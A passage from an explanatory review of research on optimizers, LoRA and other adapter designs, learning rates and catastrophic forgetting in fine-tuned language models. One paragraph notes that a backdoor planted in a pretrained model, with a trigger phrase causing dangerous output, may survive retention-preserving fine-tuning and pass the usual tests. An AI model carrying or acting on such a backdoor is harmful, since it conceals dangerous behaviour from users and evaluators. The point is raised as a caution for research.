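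To explain this, they approximate each layer's contribution to forgetting as half the average squared length of ΔW·x, where x is the layer's input on the pretraining data and ΔW is the change in its weights. Models pretrained with AdamW had sparser layer inputs, with most of the magnitude in a few entries.

AdamW behaves roughly like sign descent. If it moves every weight in a layer by s, each output changes by at most s times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the layer's input x. This limit is s for the sparse input (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2s for (½, ½, ½, ½), which has the same Euclidean length. So sparse inputs limit the damage an AdamW step can do. The corresponding limit for Muon depends only on the Euclidean length of x, so sparsity doesn't lower it.

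Liu and colleagues prove that using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning keeps forgetting within a constant factor of the best possible in a family of related optimizers. The proof assumes that pretraining shapes the inputs in an idealized way and that each layer contributes separately. At 7 billion parameters, they had no suitable model pretrained with Muon, so they could test only one pretrained with AdamW. AdamW beat Muon at fine-tuning that model, which is consistent with a benefit from matching optimizers but could also mean that AdamW is better for that task.

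Using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning doesn't guarantee the best overall result either. Muon throughout gave a much better trade-off than AdamW throughout on general instructions, a slightly better one on code and a slightly worse one on mathematics, although the Muon model had started ahead on all three. This supports the earlier conclusion that we have to specify the optimizer when we make a claim about coordinates and forgetting, and it shows that the optimizer used in pretraining matters too.

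### Forgetting little by learning little

Some studies from 2026 still favour LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) trained the language model BERT on four text classification tasks in turn. Over five runs, average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5 per cent compared with 59.5.

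We can use these figures to calculate each model's average accuracy right after learning each task. Forgetting is averaged over the three earlier tasks, so we add three-quarters of it to the final average accuracy across all four tasks. This gives about 79 per cent for full fine-tuning and 60 per cent for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60 per cent on average, so the LoRA models had apparently learned very little and had little to forget.

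The training settings probably explain why. Pandey used the same learning rate, 0.00002, for both methods and put adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and performs poorly when applied only to attention layers. A replication with RoBERTa used the same settings, so it has the same problem. In that replication, LoRA forgot 1.7 points and full fine-tuning forgot 24.2, with final accuracies of 59.3 and 64.8 per cent respectively.

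Pandey credits the low forgetting mainly to freezing most of the model, not to low rank. Freezing the whole network except the output layer gave 3.1 points of forgetting, close to LoRA's 2.6 in the same tests. Training the last of the twelve layers as well gave 13.2. This is good evidence against crediting the product form, but a frozen network also learns less, so it doesn't show that freezing gives a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, forgot 15.5 points but ended at 67.0 per cent accuracy, the highest of the methods on this task sequence. With six tasks, LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6 points, but it lost about 36 points on one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

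Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, takes a different approach and tries to predict LoRA's forgetting from the directions of the tasks' gradients. Let θ be the smallest angle between any gradient direction of the old task and any of the new one. The proposed law is

forgetting = a·(1 − cos²θ) + b,

with a and b fitted to the data. On artificial tasks, the correlation between 1 − cos²θ and forgetting was 0.994. The fitted a is positive, so forgetting increases as the tasks' directions separate. The tangent kernel suggests the opposite, since perpendicular gradients don't interfere to first order.

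Steele suggests that tasks with more distinct directions were also harder to retain. If so, the angle is partly a proxy for difficulty and doesn't explain the forgetting. The derivation doesn't support the law either, because it begins with a term proportional to cos θ, which shrinks as the tasks separate, and replaces it with one that grows. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, the correlation between angle and forgetting across pairs of tasks was −0.507, the opposite sign from the one the law predicts. It was positive, at 0.525, only in an analysis of separate layers.

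Steele also reports that rank hardly matters when the angles are large. On the artificial tasks, forgetting was nearly the same from rank 1 to rank 32. The support is weaker on CIFAR-100, where forgetting was 8.6 points at rank 4, 13.5 at rank 8 and 12.7 at rank 16. The study doesn't include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA forgets less. Keeping a separate adapter for each task and never merging them prevented forgetting entirely, because the shared weights stay frozen, but the system has to identify which adapter to use.

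All these studies count retention as a benefit, but some of what a model retains may be harmful. Suppose an attacker has planted a *backdoor* in a pretrained model, so that a certain phrase triggers dangerous output. A fine-tuning method that preserves old behaviour well may preserve the backdoor too. The usual retention tests don't contain the trigger phrase, so a model with a working backdoor could score as well on them as one without.

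## Six adapter designs compared with tuned learning rates

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to LoRA that change its formula or its starting point, and they usually report better results than LoRA's. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared LoRA with five of these alternatives. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and repeated the runs with three random seeds. The six methods learned new tasks about equally well, but some forgot several times as much as others.

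### Six formulas and where they start

In the table, W0 is the pretrained matrix, s is α/r, and B and A are the adapter's two factors. As before, each pattern in a matrix has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, which is its singular value.

| Method | Adapted matrix | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | W0 + sBA | B = 0, A random |
| DoRA | W0 + sBA, with each row rescaled to a trainable length | as LoRA, with the row lengths of W0 |
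| PiSSA | (W0 − sB0A0) + sBA | sB0A0 holds the r strongest patterns of W0 |
| MiLoRA | (W0 − sB0A0) + sBA | sB0A0 holds the r weakest patterns of W0 |
| OFT | W0R, where R rotates separate blocks of inputs | R = I |
| HRA | W0R, where R is a product of reflections | the reflections cancel in pairs |

All six designs start from the pretrained model's function. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) trains the strongest patterns in the matrix, which it treats as the most important, to make training converge faster. *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains the weakest patterns and freezes the strong ones to preserve pretrained knowledge.

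OFT builds each block of R as (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, where Q is a trainable matrix with Qᵀ = −Q. If a block acts on two inputs and Q has off-diagonal entries −q and q, the block is a rotation by 2·arctan q. Each reflection in HRA has the form I − 2uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector, and reverses the direction of u. Neither method can change W0's singular values, the lengths of its rows or the angles between them.

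LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA all add a trainable product to a frozen matrix, but they freeze different matrices, so they can reach different weights. Suppose W0 is the diagonal matrix (3, 1), with r = 1 and s = 1. LoRA can reach (3, 2) by adding 1 to the second entry. PiSSA freezes (0, 1), so to reach (3, 2) it would have to add (3, 1), which has rank 2 when only rank 1 is allowed. But PiSSA can reach (0, 2), which LoRA cannot. PiSSA and MiLoRA can change W0 by a matrix of rank up to 2r. DoRA can reach everything that LoRA can, and can also rescale the rows. Designs with the same number of trainable parameters can therefore have different model classes, so the study compares whole designs, not coordinates alone.

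The starting point also affects the first update. As with the factored linear networks, a gradient step changes the matrix by −η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA), where G is the gradient with respect to the whole matrix. In the example, PiSSA's first step moves the top left entry six times as far as a direct step would and leaves the bottom right entry unchanged. MiLoRA's first step moves the bottom right entry twice as far as a direct step would and leaves the top left entry unchanged. The experiments used AdamW, so these multiples don't carry over exactly, but they suggest why PiSSA might need a lower learning rate.

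### How one learning rate can pick the winner

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. The table shows a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model's percentage accuracy on mathematics, with the same rank and batch size throughout.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Best rate for each | 20.5 | 20.7 |

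An experimenter who tried only the first rate would conclude that PiSSA is much better, while one who tried only the third would conclude the reverse. In a small Qwen3 model, the loss at the start of training curved about ten times as sharply for PiSSA as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. This agrees with the standard theory that sharper curvature requires smaller steps.

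The ranking of PiSSA and LoRA also reverses between the original papers. Meng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, and Llama-2-7B solved 53.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems with PiSSA and 42.3 per cent with LoRA. Wang and colleagues took their settings from earlier work without tuning them, and got 58.2 per cent with PiSSA, 60.6 with LoRA and 63.5 with MiLoRA. The two papers also used different amounts of training data, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

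Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for LoRA and its variants, the best scores were generally within one or two points of each other. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants and also found that well-configured LoRA matched or beat most of them.

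Li and colleagues surveyed 64 papers behind the methods in a widely used software library, a different set from Lee's. Only nine documented training both the new method and its main competitor more than once and reported the resulting uncertainty. Only seven documented tuning the learning rate separately for each method on validation data. Most of the others were unclear, so their experiments may have had these controls, but a reader can't tell whether their gains came from the parametrization or the learning rate.

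### Similar scores, different forgetting

For their own comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code. They trained all methods on the same data, adapted the same weight matrices and used roughly the same number of trainable parameters for each method. The mathematics runs covered three adapter sizes.

For each method, model and size, they tried five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. For mathematics, they kept the rate with the best average score on held-out problems, and for code, the rate with the lowest loss on held-out answers. They measured forgetting as the rise in average loss per token on 200 Wikipedia documents. The table gives the Llama results, with accuracy in per cent.

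| Method | Python problems (HumanEval+) | Rise in general loss after code | GSM8K, largest adapters | Rise in general loss after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 37.0 | 0.011 | 71.9 | 0.049 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 0.014 | 72.0 | 0.051 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 0.043 | 70.3 | 0.065 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8 | 0.023 | 70.7 | 0.094 |
| OFT | 39.0 | 0.025 | 71.8 | 0.037 |
| HRA | 35.6 | 0.015 | 71.0 | 0.099 |

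The best and worst HumanEval+ scores differed by eight problems out of 164. On a second set of Python problems, the scores ranged from 53.9 to 56.1 per cent, and PiSSA came last. On Qwen, every average mathematics score was between 82.6 and 83.9 per cent. Forgetting was small in absolute terms but varied much more than the scores in relative terms. A rise of 0.043 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 4 per cent less probability, compared with 1 per cent for a rise of 0.011.

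The comparison covered six mathematics settings, two code settings and four settings for an image model. LoRA forgot least in 9 of these 12. OFT forgot least on Llama with the largest mathematics adapters, and HRA forgot least at one adapter size on the image model. On Qwen with the smallest mathematics adapters, MiLoRA forgot least and LoRA forgot most.

That last exception shows a weakness in choosing the learning rate by task score. For LoRA on Qwen, this method chose a rate of 0.001 at rank 7 and 0.00001 at rank 14. Test accuracy was almost the same, at 83.1 and 83.2 per cent, but the general loss rose by 0.024 at rank 7 and by 0.002 at rank 14. When scores barely depend on the rate, the choice of rate can come down to chance, and forgetting may depend more on that choice than on the adapter. As a check, Li and colleagues chose the rate from two seeds and measured forgetting on the third.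 LoRA still forgot least in 8 of the 12 settings, but its lead over DoRA in average ranking shrank.

The evidence against PiSSA is stronger. On Llama, it forgot more than LoRA even though its selected learning rates were lower (a third of LoRA's for code and a tenth for the largest mathematics adapters). When all six methods used the same rate, PiSSA forgot the most in all 39 complete language comparisons. PiSSA also contributed no points to the learning-forgetting frontier for Llama, where many of the points came from OFT.

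The range of learning rates tested also affects the results. For HRA on the Llama mathematics task, the selected rate was the highest in the range at all three sizes, so Li and colleagues later tried higher ones. At the middle size, this raised accuracy from 70.3 to 71.4 per cent, but the increase in general loss more than doubled, from 0.052 to 0.113.

On the image model, the ranking of the methods depended on the retention measure. Li and colleagues taught the model 28 individual objects, one at a time, using LoRA or OFT. LoRA changed the images for unrelated prompts less than OFT did at all four adapter sizes, but OFT had the lower prediction loss on ordinary captioned photographs at three of them. The language results rest mainly on loss, so a test of the models' writing might rank the methods differently.

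### Putting back parts of the old weights

To find which weight changes produced the new skill and the forgetting, Li and colleagues edited the finished models without further training. They first restored the original singular values of every adapted matrix and kept the new directions. This changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points across 108 language models. In the image model, they also combined the new singular values with the old directions, and nearly all of the gain disappeared, so the new skill lies mostly in the directions.

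A small update tends to change directions more than singular values. If W0 is again diagonal with entries 3 and 1, adding 0.1 to an off-diagonal entry changes the singular values only to about 3.002 and 0.999, whereas adding 0.1 to the first diagonal entry changes 3 to 3.1. An n-by-n matrix has n² entries but only n singular values, and Li and colleagues prove that a small update in a random direction changes the singular values by about 1/√n of the update's length. For n = 4,096, that is about 1.6 per cent. On Llama with the largest adapters, they measured this share at about 3 to 4 per cent for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and 11 per cent for MiLoRA.

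Next, they divided the patterns into thirds by original strength and restored the original directions of one third at a time, again with the original singular values. The table shows the results of restoring the strongest third after mathematics training with the largest adapters.

| Method | Change in general loss, Llama | Change in accuracy, Llama (points) | Change in accuracy, Qwen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
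| LoRA | −0.025 | −27.4 | −1.0 |
| DoRA | −0.023 | −27.0 | −0.2 |
| PiSSA | −0.063 | −71.2 | −87.3 |
| MiLoRA | −0.049 | −5.8 | 0.0 |
| OFT | −0.034 | −19.0 | +1.0 |
| HRA | −0.089 | −11.1 | −77.6 |

In all 42 combinations of method, model and adapter size, restoring the strongest third reduced average forgetting more than restoring either of the other thirds. In 17 of these, restoring one of the other thirds changed the weights more, so the size of the edit does not explain the result. The result fits the earlier finding that weakening LoRA's intruder dimensions, which are new patterns among the strongest, reduces forgetting.

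Undoing the changes to the strongest third of the patterns did not affect the new skill as consistently. On Llama, it removed all of PiSSA's accuracy. Keeping only those changes preserved PiSSA's accuracy to within a point in every language setting, so its new skill and most of its forgetting lie in the same patterns, the ones PiSSA was designed to train. On Qwen, undoing the changes barely reduced LoRA's accuracy with the largest adapters, but reduced it by 50 and 82 points at the two smaller sizes. The edit therefore shows where forgetting occurs but is not a reliable way to reverse it.

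### Why rotations don't protect old answers

OFT was meant to retain pretrained knowledge by preserving the geometry of the weights. HRA preserves the same geometry, but it led to the most forgetting when Llama was trained on mathematics with the largest adapters.

Old answers depend on how a matrix acts on old inputs, and a rotation changes that. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the input by 10 degrees, the output is about (2.95, 0.17). The rotation preserves the singular values, row lengths and angles between rows, because these don't depend on how the rows are oriented relative to the inputs.

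The constraint also adds little, because the other methods barely change this geometry. Li and colleagues measured *hyperspherical energy*, which summarizes how evenly the row directions are spread and which OFT aims to preserve. With the largest adapters, it changed by less than 0.01 per cent on average for all six methods. Small differences in geometry did not predict forgetting either. On Llama, PiSSA changed the angles between rows less than LoRA did but forgot more in every seed.

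### When OFT comes out ahead

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, found instead that OFT often had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. They trained adapters on mathematics and medicine, then tested general abilities such as following instructions, answering factual questions and reasoning. With about 20 million trainable parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, OFT gained 11.6 points on mathematics and lost 2.6 on general abilities. LoRA gained 7.2 and lost 7.8, and PiSSA gained 9.2 and lost 22.2.

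However, they trained every adapter at a learning rate of 0.0002 and ran each configuration once. When Li and colleagues tuned the rates in their language experiments, they selected 0.0001 to 0.0003 for OFT and 0.00001 to 0.0001 for PiSSA. The shared rate therefore suited OFT well but was probably too high for PiSSA. When a smaller Llama model was trained on mathematics with PiSSA, its accuracy in that subject fell from 27.8 to 0.7 per cent, which looks more like failed training than ordinary forgetting.

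The learning rate may not explain OFT's lead over LoRA, because LoRA's selected rate on Llama was usually 0.0003, close to the shared one. The studies also differ in batch size, training length and how they measure retention. A comparison that tunes each method and tests general abilities as well as loss could show which of these differences matter.

Huang and colleagues also compared each model's internal activations on general test questions before and after training. Models whose activations stayed more similar tended to forget less, with a correlation of −0.76 between similarity and forgetting. This fits the rotation example, in which retention depends on what the layers do with old inputs.

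They also found that training often went past the best trade-off. When they scaled back all of OFT's rotations in the finished Qwen mathematics model, its mathematics score rose from 46.9 to 48.1 per cent and its general score from 44.4 to 47.5. A ranking of finished models therefore partly reflects how far each method moved the weights.
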